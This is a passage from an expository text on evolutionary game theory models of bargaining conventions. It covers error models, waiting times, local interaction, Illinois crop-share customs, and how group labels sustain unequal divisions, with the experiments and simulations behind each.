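With uniform errors, changes in either direction start with greedy demands, as in Young's model, so allowing generous demands makes no difference.

With logit errors, generous demands do matter. Nearly all A-agents would have to ask for less, but each gives up only one step. Their concessions total 1.00d, exactly the smallest total needed to move in the other direction, so the Nash solution remains the point of balance. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that this is true in general.

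Logit intentional errors remove the generous demands. The cheapest way to lower A's share is now for B-agents to ask for more, which costs 1.73d because they have more to lose. The cheapest way to raise it still costs 1.00d. A's share therefore rises until the two costs are equal, which happens when

(f/t)² = −f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of B's payoff. The Nash solution satisfies the same equation without the square. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that the new division always lies between the Nash and egalitarian solutions whenever those two differ.

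### Memory retrieval on a short menu

This robustness depends on having many possible divisions. When agents can make only three demands, such as the 10, 50 and 90 in the previous section, generous errors can be the easiest way for a population to leave an unequal convention. The kind of error can then determine whether the equal split survives.

The 2024 model by Bilancini and colleagues shows when this happens. They interpret the number of past demands that an agent retrieves as its working memory. As described earlier, the side with the better memory can get the larger share in the long run only if the unequal split leaves the weaker side at least about 29.3% of the total. Their formulas also imply a second condition. If the weaker side retrieves k₁ demands and the other a larger number k₂, then, leaving aside rounding and assuming linear payoffs, the weaker side's share must also be more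 than

1 − k₂/(2k₁).

If the samples are 10 and 12, for example, the second condition requires at least 40%. A small advantage in memory therefore matters only when the unequal splits are fairly mild. Once the larger sample is more than about 1.4 times the smaller one, the 29.3% limit applies instead, and further memory makes no difference.

That limit exists only because the better-informed side sometimes asks for too little by mistake. Suppose each side can demand 20, 50 or 80, the better-informed side usually gets 80, and its members sample 20 demands while members of the weaker side sample 10. Three mistaken demands for 20 in a sample of ten are enough to make a member of the weaker side try for 80, so this convention is fragile and the equal split prevails in the long run.

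If errors were intentional, those generous mistakes would not occur. Bilancini and colleagues' formulas then imply that leaving the unequal convention takes eight errors and moving from the equal split to the unequal convention takes six, so the better-informed side gets 80 in the long run. More generally, the 29.3% limit disappears and only the condition on k₂/k₁ remains. With twice the working memory, the better-informed side can get the larger share even on very harsh menus. Intentional errors can therefore make payoffs more equal in the contract game and much less equal in a demand game with few options.

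### The objection that errors can justify anything

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if error rates can vary freely from one situation to another, any convention that would persist without errors can be the long-run prediction for some set of error rates that all shrink to zero. A theorist could therefore obtain any of these conventions as the prediction by choosing a suitable error rule.

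Their example is a game in which two players each choose option 1 or option 2. If both choose 1, each gets 8, and if both choose 2, each gets 6. If they choose differently, the player who chose 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. When everyone chooses 1, about 40% of the population must err before option 2 becomes the best reply. The reverse change takes about 60%. With uniform errors, the population therefore spends nearly all its time with everyone choosing 2, although everyone would be better off if all chose 1.

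Bergin and Lipman question whether people who already earn the highest possible payoff would experiment as often as people who earn less. Suppose people err at rate eᵃ when most of the population chooses 1 and at rate e otherwise. In a large population, the prediction reverses if a is greater than 3/2, because 0.4a is then greater than 0.6. If the error rate is 1% under the worse convention, the reversal requires a rate below 0.1% under the better one.

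The limiting prediction depends on how the error rates shrink, and it stays the same if agents always err half as often under one convention as under another. But it may be a poor guide when errors are not very rare, as the three-demand example from the beginning shows. Leaving the equal split takes four errors, and leaving the 30–70 convention takes three. If we ignore the 70–30 convention and errors are half as common under 30–70, the population's long-run share of time at the equal split becomes 1/(1 + 8e), where e is the error rate under the equal split. This share still approaches 100% as errors become rarer, but when e is 5% it is 71%, compared with 95% if errors are equally common under both conventions.

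Logit error rates shrink faster for agents with more to lose, which is why logit errors can change the prediction in the contract game. Bergin and Lipman's theorem is therefore relevant to an error rule that economists commonly use, not only to rules that someone might construct to change the prediction.

In reply, some researchers have tried to explain where error rates come from. Van Damme and Weibull modelled them as a compromise between the payoff an error loses and the effort of avoiding it. Kolstad reports in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that this makes errors rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a game with two options is the convention that takes more errors to leave. The original prediction therefore still holds. Kolstad argues that this is because players attend to payoff losses, and that the effort of avoiding errors is not essential to the result.

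Another reply applies when agents interact only with their neighbours. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, show that for any given pattern of error rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is again the unique prediction once the population exceeds some minimum size. The result is strong for choices between two conventions, but it does not settle which of many divisions a bargaining population will adopt.

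Bergin and Lipman concluded that economists needed to study errors more carefully and find justifiable restrictions on them. Experimenters can help, because they can observe which errors people make without waiting for the long run.

### What people's errors look like

Hwang and colleagues tested their assumptions in a contract game with 100 students in Hong Kong. In each of five sessions, ten people on one side played against ten on the other for 200 periods. They could choose among five contracts and saw how many people on the other side had chosen each contract in the previous period. They knew their own payoffs but not the other side's, which made it hard to apply a fairness norm from outside the laboratory.

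More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 errors, 844 (83%) were intentional, meaning that the person chose a contract that would have paid them more than their best reply if both sides had agreed on it. Many random errors would also be intentional, because people whose best reply paid them little had mostly better-paying contracts left to choose from. Based on the figures the researchers report for different groups, random errors would have been intentional about 62% of the time, so the bias toward intentional errors is real but smaller than the 83% suggests.

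People also erred more often when they had less to lose. About 11% of choices were errors in the groups whose usual contract gave them relatively little, compared with 2% or 3% in the groups that did better. Errors became rarer during the sessions, whereas the standard models assume a constant rate.

In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) found that people playing a coordination game on a network chose best replies even more often, 96% of the time. Errors were again rarer when they reduced the player's payoff more. They also varied with the payoffs people had recently received, in a way that suggests trial and error. A model in which errors depend only on the current situation would not capture this pattern.

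In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016), groups of 20 people played a two-option game for 200 rounds. Each group contained two types of player who preferred different options, but everyone did better when more of the others chose the same option as they did. More than 92% of choices were best replies. Hwang and Rey-Bellet report that players in this study erred 2.25% of the time when their best reply was the option they preferred and 20.85% of the time when it was the other one.

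This large difference fits intentional errors, since people mostly deviated towards what they wanted. It also fits the idea that people err more when their best reply has a lower payoff. The two explanations are hard to separate when people have only two options, which is partly why Hwang and colleagues used five contracts. Lim and Neary's results also contradict the logit rule in one respect, because the frequency of errors depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the error itself. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to show they were unhappy with the current outcome, which is more forward-looking than any of these models allow.

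Hwang and colleagues infer from their data that the egalitarian solution is the most likely of the four to be the long-run norm, but only one of their five sessions settled on the egalitarian contract. Three settled on the Nash contract, and one on the contract that is both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the logit solution. The researchers point out that 200 periods are too few to reveal a long-run norm. In three pilot sessions where people could see the other side's payoffs, all groups reached the egalitarian contract within a few periods, probably because they brought an existing norm with them.

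The theory of intentional errors assumes that generous errors never happen, but in the experiment they made up 17% of all errors. If that proportion stayed the same as errors became rarer, the predicted division in the limit would be the same as when errors can go in any direction, because a constant factor does not affect the limit. The egalitarian solution follows only if generous errors disappear faster than greedy ones.

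At the error rates seen in the laboratory, the bias towards greedy errors may still matter more than the limit of vanishing error rates. With 100 agents on each side and uniform error rates, upsetting the contract that gives A 0.618 takes 39 generous errors or 51 greedy ones. If 17% of errors are generous and all of these name the other side's favourite contract, a rough calculation shows that greedy errors are more likely to upset it unless the overall error rate is below about half a percent, compared with about 7% in Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

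## How long the selected division takes to appear

A lower error rate or larger samples of past demands make the long-run prediction sharper but slower to come true. The thresholds in Young's model of the three-demand game, 40% at the equal split and about 29% for the favoured side of a 70–30 division, show how steep this trade-off is.

Suppose each demand in a sample has a 5% chance of being the required error, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that one sample contains enough errors to make an agent give way.

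| Demands sampled | At the equal split | At 70–30, favoured side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11 |
| 20 | 3 in a million | 3 in 10,000 | 115 |
| 50 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 120,000 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 110 billion |

With samples of ten, the convention changes quickly, but the population is less reliably at the predicted division. If one such sample were enough to change the convention, the population would spend about 85% of its time at the equal split. With samples of 100, the equal split is overwhelmingly favoured, but a population that starts elsewhere will practically never reach it. At a million samples a second, an agent at 70–30 would take about four and a half years to switch, and an agent at the equal split would take about 500 billion years.

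The calculation leaves out several details of Young's model. In that model, agents who err choose at random, so only some of their errors are of the required kind. Successive samples come from the same record, so a cluster of errors can appear in many of them. After one agent gives way, the lower demand must also spread through the other side's samples before the convention changes. Some of these details would shorten the wait and others would lengthen it, but they are unlikely to remove the trade-off.

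### Strangers and neighbours

When agents respond to what everyone did in the last period, larger populations need more simultaneous errors to change convention. A 40% threshold requires 40 errors among 100 agents and 400 among 1,000. With a constant error rate, the expected time to reach the predicted convention grows exponentially with the number of agents (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, 2016). Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) concluded that history largely determines what a large population does when anyone can meet anyone.

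Waiting times are a difficulty for the contract-game results because some of them need very large populations to avoid ties between neighbouring divisions. Hwang and Rey-Bellet acknowledge that the problem becomes more serious as the population approaches infinity.

Ellison's 1993 paper also shows how local interaction can prevent long waits in large populations. Suppose agents sit around a ring, choose between two options and interact only with the person on either side. The risk-dominant option is the better reply for an agent who has one neighbour using each option. If two adjacent agents try it by mistake, both will keep it, since each now has one neighbour who uses it. The agents on either side of the pair now have such a neighbour too, so they switch, and the option spreads around the ring. Two adjacent errors are enough to start this process however long the ring is, and a longer ring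 has more places where it can start. The waiting time therefore has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the size of the population.

Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found a similar contrast across networks. New behaviour took over slowly in well-connected networks and quickly in poorly connected ones that resemble lines or grids. Diseases spread fastest where people are well connected, because a single contact can pass on an infection. An agent in a coordination game, however, has little reason to switch until several of its contacts have.

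The ring argument does not carry over directly to dividing a sum of 100. Suppose an agent must make the same demand of both neighbours, one of whom asks for 50 and the other for 70. The agent gets 50 in total by asking for 50, but 60 by asking for 30. One neighbour who asks for 50 is therefore not enough to keep the agent asking for 50, and a small group of agents who ask for half can lose members at its edges.

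### Reaching a division in small steps

A population can also reach the selected convention sooner if it can settle in other conventions along the way. In *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability*, Ellison (2000) developed a test that accounts for this. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of errors that can lead a population out of it. Its coradius is the smallest number of errors that can bring a population to it from the least favourable starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of the order of 1/e^coradius, where e is the error rate. In the three-demand game with samples of ten, the equal split has a radius of four and a coradius of three.

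If agents sample 30 demands and can ask for any multiple of 10 from 20 to 80, leaving the equal split takes 6 errors and jumping straight from 80–20 to the equal split takes 12, so the simple test is inconclusive. But the population can also move from 80–20 to the equal split through 70–30 and 60–40, in steps that take 4, 5 and 5 errors.

The errors in these steps add up to 14, more than the 12 needed for the direct jump, but they don't all have to occur together. Both intermediate divisions are conventions, so the population can stay at each one until the next errors arrive. Ellison's modified coradius subtracts an allowance for these intermediate conventions. In this example it is five, the number of errors in the step that needs the most. Since this is less than the equal split's radius of six, the equal split is stochastically stable, and at a 5% error rate the wait is on the order of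 three million periods. If all 12 errors of the direct jump had to occur together, the wait would be about four quadrillion periods.

A finer menu therefore helps the population reach the predicted division sooner by making each step easier. It also makes that division easier to leave, so the population will spend more of its time at neighbouring divisions unless errors are very rare or samples are large.

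### When errors are common

The longest waits arise because the theory lets the error rate approach zero. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, studied error rates that people might actually have. Their agents choose between an old option and a new one. Two agents get 1 each if both use the old option, 1 + a each if both use the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone starts with the old option. Agents revise their choices one at a time, respond to the share of the whole population using each option, and make logit errors.

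Kreindler and Young measure noise by the initial error rate, which is the probability that an agent chooses the new option when nobody else is using it. For any given advantage a, the expected wait until most agents have switched grows exponentially with the population if noise is below a critical level, but stays under a fixed limit for any population size if noise is above that level. Once the initial error rate exceeds about 12%, any positive advantage, however small, is enough to keep the wait under such a limit.

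With little noise, adoption stalls once as many agents go back to the old option as try the new one. More noise or a larger advantage for the new option removes this stalling point. The following figures come from a rough calculation with Kreindler and Young's equations for a very large population.

| Advantage of the new option | Initial error rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Adoption stalls at about 8% |
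| 100% | 5% | Half have switched after about 13 revisions per agent, and over 99% eventually do |
| 10% | 12% | Half have switched after about 16 revisions per agent, but adoption levels off at about 79% |

Kreindler and Young put the wait at around 20 to 50 revisions per agent when the initial error rate is about 5% and the advantage is large enough. This is similar to the waits in Ellison's ring and short enough to matter in practice. But as the last row shows, noise that lets a small advantage prevail quickly can also leave many agents using the other option at any given time.

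The noise can come from differences in preference instead of mistakes, because the same equations describe agents who always choose what is best for them but have fixed differences in how much they like each option. A varied population may therefore change conventions faster than a uniform one.

Selection can also be fast when agents have both local and random contacts. Ellison and colleagues give an example in which each agent responds to its two neighbours on a ring and two agents drawn at random. An agent gets 2 for matching on the better option and 1 for matching on the other. Without errors, small clusters that use the better option tend to shrink, because an agent adopts it only if at least two of its four contacts use it. If agents err more than 6.5% of the time, the population quickly reaches a state where roughly 90% use the better option, and then stays near that state for a long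 time.

*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) establishes an upper limit on the waiting time that holds for any network, even one whose links keep changing, and for several competing innovations. The limit applies only if agents are sufficiently willing to try something new before others do. When an innovation's advantage is small compared with the benefit of matching others, or when random influences on choices are weak, a population can take a very long time to adopt it.

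These findings may not apply to bargaining. Kreindler and Young's theorem covers only games with two options, while a bargaining population may have dozens of possible divisions. Arieli and colleagues allow more options, but their innovations are better for everyone once enough people adopt them, whereas a move from 70–30 to 50–50 makes one side worse off. Ellison and colleagues say that their method extends to some games with more than two options, if there is enough noise to eliminate the competing conventions but not so much that agents choose almost at random.

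### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, simulated the division problem itself. They thought that Young's result was a weak explanation of fairness because it might take so long to come true. Their example is a population of 10,000 agents who divide ten dimes, with two-thirds asking for four and one-third for six. An agent who asks for four always gets it. An agent who asks for five gets it only from those who ask for five or less, so asking for five pays better only if

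5 × (2/3 + x) > 4,

where x is the share of the population that has switched from six to five. This requires 1,334 agents to switch at the same time. If each of the agents asking for six tried five with probability 5%, the chance of that happening in a given period would be less than 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰.

Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid. In each generation, every agent made the same demand of its eight nearest neighbours, added up what it received and then copied the neighbour with the highest total if that total was higher than its own. Starting from random demands, the whole population came to ask for five in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. The exceptions all began with fewer than 17 agents asking for five.

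Simulations that varied the grid and the copying rule separately showed that this was due to agents keeping the same neighbours rather than to copying the best performer. With fixed neighbours, equal division took over in 9,972 of 10,000 runs. When agents instead met and copied eight others chosen at random each generation, it took over in only 6,833. The figures were almost the same, 9,973 and 6,964, under a milder rule in which agents copied any more successful demand with a probability that depended on its success.

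A group of agents who ask for five expands at its edge. Just behind the edge, an agent's eight neighbours all ask for five, so it receives 8 × 5 = 40. An agent across the edge who asks for six gets nothing from the three neighbours who ask for five, so it can receive at most 5 × 6 = 30. Agents at the edge therefore copy those behind them who ask for five.

Greedier agents can make brief gains. If an agent asks for nine and its five neighbours on its own side each ask for one, it gets 5 × 9 = 45, so all its neighbours copy it. The agents now asking for nine get nothing when they meet one another, and within two more generations those asking for five have regained the lost territory and spread further.

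Skyrms had earlier explained fair division by assuming that agents who make the same demand meet more often than they would by chance, and critics questioned this assumption. The grid model doesn't need it, because such meetings result from agents copying their neighbours.

The model also assumes that agents can see what their neighbours earn and that they imitate instead of working out a best reply. An agent who asks for five, with six neighbours asking for five and two asking for six, gets 30 but would get 32 by asking for four. An agent of Young's kind would switch to four, so the rapid spread of fairness may not extend to populations of best repliers.

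The agents on the grid also have no visible labels. Such labels can sustain unequal divisions between groups, as Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues discuss in *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*.

### Regional customs in Illinois

The Illinois farm leases described at the beginning illustrate local conformity outside a simulation. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, analysed 935 crop-share contracts from a 1995 survey. In the north, about 95% of the contracts gave the tenant half of the crop. In the south, 14% gave the tenant half, 31% three-fifths and 53.5% two-thirds. Young and Burke suggest that bargainers favour simple fractions because they help avoid a long and unpleasant negotiation. Half shares are common elsewhere too, and made up about two-thirds of the contracts in a 1970s sample from West Bengal.

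Their model combines this kind of custom with economic incentives. Landlords offer contracts, and tenants accept any that pay at least what they could earn elsewhere. A landlord prefers a higher rent but also prefers to use the same contract as the neighbours, and makes logit errors. If all the available fractions are equally attractive in themselves, the long-run probability of a pattern of contracts is proportional to

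exp[β(R + γC)],

where R is the total rent, C is the number of neighbouring pairs of farms with the same contract, γ is the strength of conformity and β is larger when there is less noise. The most likely pattern is the one that makes R + γC as large as possible.

Young and Burke applied this to an imaginary state with soils rated 85, 70 or 60. The north has an even mix of the best and middle soils, and the south an even mix of the middle and worst. Tenants need to earn at least 32. Without conformity, landlords would give them 40% on the best soil, 50% on the middle soil and 60% on the worst. With moderate conformity, most northern farms used 50% and most southern farms 60%, whatever their soil.

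Stronger conformity made each region more uniform but did not merge the two customs. A single custom would have to give tenants 60%, since those on the worst soil would accept nothing less. Northern landlords would then earn 7 less on each farm with middling soil, and 8.5 less on each farm with the best soil, than if they gave tenants 50%. Separate customs cause mismatches only along the border, where a large state has a small proportion of its farms. The regions are therefore predicted to keep different customs in the long run, so regional differences need not be temporary remnants of history.

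Young and Burke show the simulated pattern after 1,000 periods, with each farm renegotiating about once per period. If leases were renewed every year, that would be a thousand years. The simulation is therefore better evidence that regional customs can last than of how they arose in Illinois.

A companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (Burke and Young, 2000), gives stronger evidence that the customs affect what people earn. On farms with similar soil, southern tenants received about 24% more of the crop than northern ones, even though farm wages were about 5% higher in the north. When tenants farmed better soil, they kept about a third of the extra surplus, and differences in the quality of their work did not explain this. Income records from 1977 to 1994 also implied average shares close to those in the 1995 survey, so the customs seem to have been stable for at least 18 years.

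However, the survey identified farms only by county, so Young and Burke could not test whether landlords copied their neighbours. *Customs and incentives in contracts* (2009) offers a different explanation based on more than 3,000 contracts. Tenants who keep only part of the harvest have a reason to skimp on work and materials, and the paper argues that the usual shares are a response to this problem across many inputs. This could explain why so few fractions are in use. Custom still seems the easier explanation for why similar soils are treated differently in the north and south, although incentives may matter too.

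Equal crop shares remain typical in northern and central Illinois, according to a report quoted in AgriNews' *Less traditional cash rent leases in 2026 survey* (2026). But fewer farms now use share contracts. *Tenure Characteristics of Illinois Farmland* reports that 2006 was the last year farmers crop-shared more land than they rented for cash. By 2024, northern farms rented 65% of their land for cash and crop-shared 17%. Landlords and tenants who still share crops have largely kept the customary division, but many others have moved to a different kind of contract. Models with a fixed set of divisions omit this way of abandoning a convention.

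## Labelled groups and lasting unequal divisions

In Illinois, distance keeps two crop-sharing customs apart. A visible label can keep customs apart even when groups live side by side and the label is unrelated to anyone's ability or needs. Axtell and colleagues added such a label to their bargaining model, and in some runs the population split into a richer and a poorer class. The theory predicts equal division in the long run, but the inequality lasted too long for them to measure its duration.

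### Private memories

Each agent plays the earlier game, with demands of 30, 50 and 70, about once per period on average. It chooses the best reply to what its own recent opponents demanded, whereas Young's agents sample a record that everyone shares. With probability ε, an agent here instead picks one of the three demands at random. A random pick is the best reply a third of the time, so at ε = 0.2 about 13% of choices are not the best reply.

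Without labels, the population can settle near the equal split or in the wasteful pattern described earlier, which Axtell and colleagues call fractious. In that pattern, agents ask for 70 or 30 and hardly ever for 50. An agent whose past opponents all asked for 70 or 30 has no reason to ask for 50. If a fraction h of them asked for 70 and the rest for 30, asking for 50 brings 50(1 − h) on average, less than the 70(1 − h) from asking for 70. Once h exceeds 4/7, asking for 30 is best. Agents therefore switch between 70 and 30 as the mix of demands they have recently met changes, and no agent belongs permanently to an upper class.

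The expected time to get from this polarised state to the equal split grows exponentially with memory length and with the number of agents. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, it is more than 100,000 periods if agents remember 13 opponents and on the order of a million if they remember 18.

Axtell and colleagues had to estimate these times by simulation because the model has too many possible states for an exact calculation. Ten agents who each remember ten demands can be in about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states, even ignoring the order of the memories.

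### How a label sustains inequality

In the labelled version, half of the agents are dark and half are light. All have the same memory length and follow the same rule, but they keep separate records of dark and light opponents and use the one that matches their current opponent.

Suppose each record holds 20 demands and each group has been demanding 50 from the other. An unequal division can then develop as follows.

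1. By chance, some light agents meet several dark agents who ask for 70. Once a light agent has more than eight such demands in its record, it does better by asking dark opponents for 30.
2. Dark agents who meet these light agents record their low demands. If at least 15 of the 20 demands in a dark agent's record are for 30 and the others are for 50, its best reply is to ask for 70.
3. Light agents now meet more demands for 70, so more of them ask for 30, which in turn leads more dark agents to ask for 70.
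4. Eventually almost every dark agent asks light agents for 70, and almost every light agent asks dark agents for 30. A light agent who asked for 50 would now usually get nothing, and a dark agent who asked for 50 would give up 20.

These events don't change an agent's records of opponents from its own group, so dark agents can go on dividing equally with each other, as can light agents. Without labels, agents who had learned to ask for 70 would also meet one another and get nothing. The label prevents these clashes by determining which agent asks for more.

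Axtell and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with four runs. The runs started from different states, but all had 50 dark and 50 light agents, a memory of 20 and ε = 0.2.

| Periods | Within the dark group | Within the light group | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| 150 | Equal | Polarised | Equal |
| 225 | Equal | Equal | Dark agents get 70, light agents 30 |
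| 260 | Equal | Polarised | Dark agents get 70, light agents 30 |

In the last run, light agents do badly against dark agents and also waste much of what they could share among themselves. No agent intends this, and nearly every agent is making the best reply to its own experience. Errors make the actual payoffs between the groups somewhat lower than 70 and 30. If every agent followed the unequal rule except for errors at this rate, dark agents would average about 58 and light agents about 27.

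The stochastically stable outcome is still equal division both within and between the groups, provided that memories are long and the population is large compared with the memory length. But when Axtell and colleagues tried to measure how long a class system takes to reach this outcome, they found the transition too rare to study, even with only ten agents of each type, a memory of ten and ε = 0.1. Under comparable conditions, the unlabelled model took only about a thousand periods to leave its polarised state.

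The payoffs may partly explain the difference. In the polarised state, two mistaken demands for 50 can make that demand worth trying. If an agent's record contains two demands for 50, four for 70 and four for 30, asking for 50 brings 30 on average, as much as asking for 30 and more than asking for 70. In the class system, a dark agent lowers its demand only after seeing at least three light agents ask for 50.

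The paper shows single runs, so it establishes that classes can form and last but not how often they form. For populations that do develop classes, the long-run prediction of equality has almost no practical value.

### Emergence or persistence

In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2018) kept the game and the labels but used a different learning rule. His agents remember what their own demands have earned rather than what their opponents did. Each agent has a score J for each of the three demands. After every game, all three scores shrink by a fraction γ, and the agent adds its latest payoff to the score of the demand it just made. It then chooses each demand with a probability proportional to exp(βJ), so a larger β makes it favour demands with higher scores more strongly.

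The ratio of β to γ largely determines which outcomes are possible. With γ at 0.05, agents have no strong preferences if β is below about 0.3, and they all come to ask for half if β is between 0.3 and 0.57. At higher values of β, several outcomes are stable. Everyone may ask for 50, everyone may ask for 30, or some agents may always ask for 70 while others always ask for 30.

A state where everyone asks for 30 is not a convention, but it lasts because agents hardly ever find out that they could get 70. With payoffs measured as fractions of the total, an agent that always receives 0.3 builds up a score of 0.3/0.05 = 6. If β is 2, it tries something else only about once in 80,000 games.

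Weisbuch next gave one labelled group of 100 agents neutral starting scores and varied the starting scores of another group of 100. A 70–30 rule between the groups was stable, but it appeared only if the second group already leaned towards asking for 70. He concludes that the model explains how discrimination persists and grows, but not how it arises among groups that start out alike. He also never found the polarised state in which agents keep changing sides, and suspects it comes from the constant rate of random choices in the original model.

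A label can therefore support a lasting unequal division under both learning rules. History matters even more for Weisbuch's agents, because those who do well almost stop experimenting. Inequality can also arise without the biased start that Weisbuch concluded was necessary. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor simulated two labelled groups that learned as in the original model but made no errors. Agents started with no memories and chose their first demands at random. Unequal conventions still arose, and when the groups were otherwise identical, each was equally likely to end up with less.

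Inequality can arise even without labels if agents have fixed neighbours. *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (Weisbuch, 2018) placed the same kind of learners on a 33-by-33 grid, where each played only with the four agents next to it. Some regions settled into a chessboard pattern, with each agent who asked for 70 surrounded by four who asked for 30, so an agent's demand depended on its position rather than on a label. This differs from the grid of imitators described earlier, where equal division nearly always took over.

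Part of this inequality was temporary. When Weisbuch raised the number of games per agent from 200,000 to 20 million, the equal split took over for β up to about 1.8, instead of 1.4. He takes this as a sign that equality would prevail if the game went on forever. For comparison, he calculates that a person playing once a day for 80 years would play 29,200 games.

### When the poor outnumber the rich

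The sizes of the two groups also affect how easily a population can leave an unequal convention. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, study a contract game between a rich group and a poor group with two contracts, one equal and one that favours the rich. Their examples include segregated bus seating in the American South, which ended after many people had defied it.

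In their model, people are more likely to deviate towards the contract that is better for their own group. They deviate towards it with probability ε, and towards the other contract with the smaller probability ε^ι, where ι is greater than 1. The larger ι is, the more intentional the errors are.

Suppose the equal contract pays everyone 50, while the unequal one pays the rich 70 and the poor 20. The unequal contract is wasteful, since its payoffs total 90 instead of 100. Rich agents accept the equal contract once at least 70/(70 + 50), or 58%, of the poor insist on it. Poor agents accept the unequal contract once at least 50/(50 + 20), or 71%, of the rich insist on it.

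| Deviations needed | 100 rich, 100 poor | 100 rich, 200 poor |
|---|---|---|
| Poor agents, to end the unequal contract | 59 | 117 |
| Rich agents, to end the equal contract | 72 | 72 |

If people only deviate towards what they want, the equal contract is stochastically stable when the groups are the same size. With twice as many poor agents as rich ones, the unequal contract is stable instead. In this example, the prediction changes once the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.22 to 1.

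This result requires intentional errors. If errors were uniform, 29 of the 100 rich agents could end the unequal contract by mistakenly offering equal terms, and the equal contract would prevail in the long run despite the difference in size. The unequal contract can prevail even if such generous errors are possible, but only if ι is greater than about 2.5. At an ordinary error rate of 1%, this means fewer than one generous error in 100,000 choices.

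As in the earlier models, intentional errors favour the smaller group only because each person deviates independently. Real protesters coordinate, which would remove much of the larger group's disadvantage. Hwang and his co-authors acknowledge that actual deviations are probably correlated and treat independence as a benchmark. They also extend the result to networks in which poor people mostly interact locally while the elite has wider connections.

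### Minorities and powerful members

LaCroix and O'Connor cite other models, by Bruner and by O'Connor, in which unequal conventions put the smaller group at a disadvantage. The usual explanation is that minority members learn about the other group faster. If 10 agents of one type and 90 of another meet at random, a minority agent faces the other type in about 91% of its games, but a majority agent does so in only about 10%. If low demands seem safest early on, the minority settles on them while the majority has hardly begun to adjust. The majority then learns to take advantage of them.

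This is consistent with a large poor group being at a disadvantage, because learning speed affects which convention forms first, while the size of the group that must deviate affects how long the convention lasts. A small group may therefore be more likely to start with the worse share but better able to overturn the convention.

A group can also get less because its members have more to lose from disagreement. Bruner and O'Connor gave every member of one group a higher payoff when demands clash, which made that group more likely to end up with the larger share. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues replicated this result.

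LaCroix and O'Connor found that a single powerful member can help a whole group. They simulated populations of 10 to 100 agents divided into two equal groups, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. In one set of runs, players could ask for 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. When demands clashed, most agents got nothing, but one member of a group of five got a positive amount. As that amount increased, the whole group became more likely to end up asking for 6 and less likely to end up with 4.

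Suppose an agent has met one opponent who asked for 5 and three who asked for 6. Asking for 4 would have earned it 16 in total. If it gets nothing when demands clash, asking for 5 would have earned only 5, so it asks for 4. If it gets 4 after a clash, asking for 5 would have earned 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, so it asks for 5. Its opponents then expect higher demands from everyone with the same label and lower their own.

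Ordinary members still benefited when agents remembered each opponent separately, as long as agents used their general experience of the group when meeting someone new. When every agent had one fixed partner from the start, only the powerful members benefited. The advantage to ordinary members therefore depends on agents applying what they learn about one member to the rest of the group.

It also means that a powerful person in a disadvantaged group can get less than a weaker person in the other group. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this to household work, where women who earn as much as their husbands still tend to do more of it. Their runs contain no errors, so a population never leaves a convention it has reached. The results are therefore about which group gets ahead first, and they show that a small difference in who belongs to a group can change which one does.

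### Making labels less informative

If inequality depends on labels, making them less reliable might undo it. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues tested this with agents who copied members of their own group who were more successful than they were. In one model, each agent also had a 2% chance per round of copying the label of an agent from either group. In another, agents sometimes misread each other's labels. In a third, labels came in degrees, as age or skin colour does, and agents could partly change their own. In all three models, unfair conventions became less stable when labels no longer reliably identified group membership.

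An agent from the disadvantaged group who adopts the other group's label gets the treatment that goes with it. As more agents do this, the label becomes less useful for predicting how an opponent will behave, and a rule such as "blue agents get 6" stops working. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues argue that modest changes in how people express social identities might therefore reduce inequality without abolishing those identities.

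This remedy depends on how easily people can change the label. Clothes and hair are much easier to change than skin colour, and accents fall somewhere in between. A dominant group may also benefit from keeping labels easy to read. Weisbuch notes that some medieval societies forced Jews and lepers to wear particular clothes so that others could discriminate against them.

### Unequal conventions among students

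Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, tested whether unequal conventions would form among people in identical positions. In 14 sessions, 172 students from Texas A&M University repeatedly played a contract game with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. Each pair could divide a dollar 60–40, 50–50 or 40–60.

The researchers varied two features. In some sessions, half the students were always "row" players and the other half always "column" players, while in others the students had no such labels. In most sessions, a student who chose the division that gave them 60 cents was guaranteed at least 30 cents, even if their partner chose differently.

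| Guaranteed 30 cents | Labels | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2 | Equal division in both |
| Yes | No | 4 | No convention in any |
| Yes | Yes | 8 | Unequal convention in 5, none in 3 |

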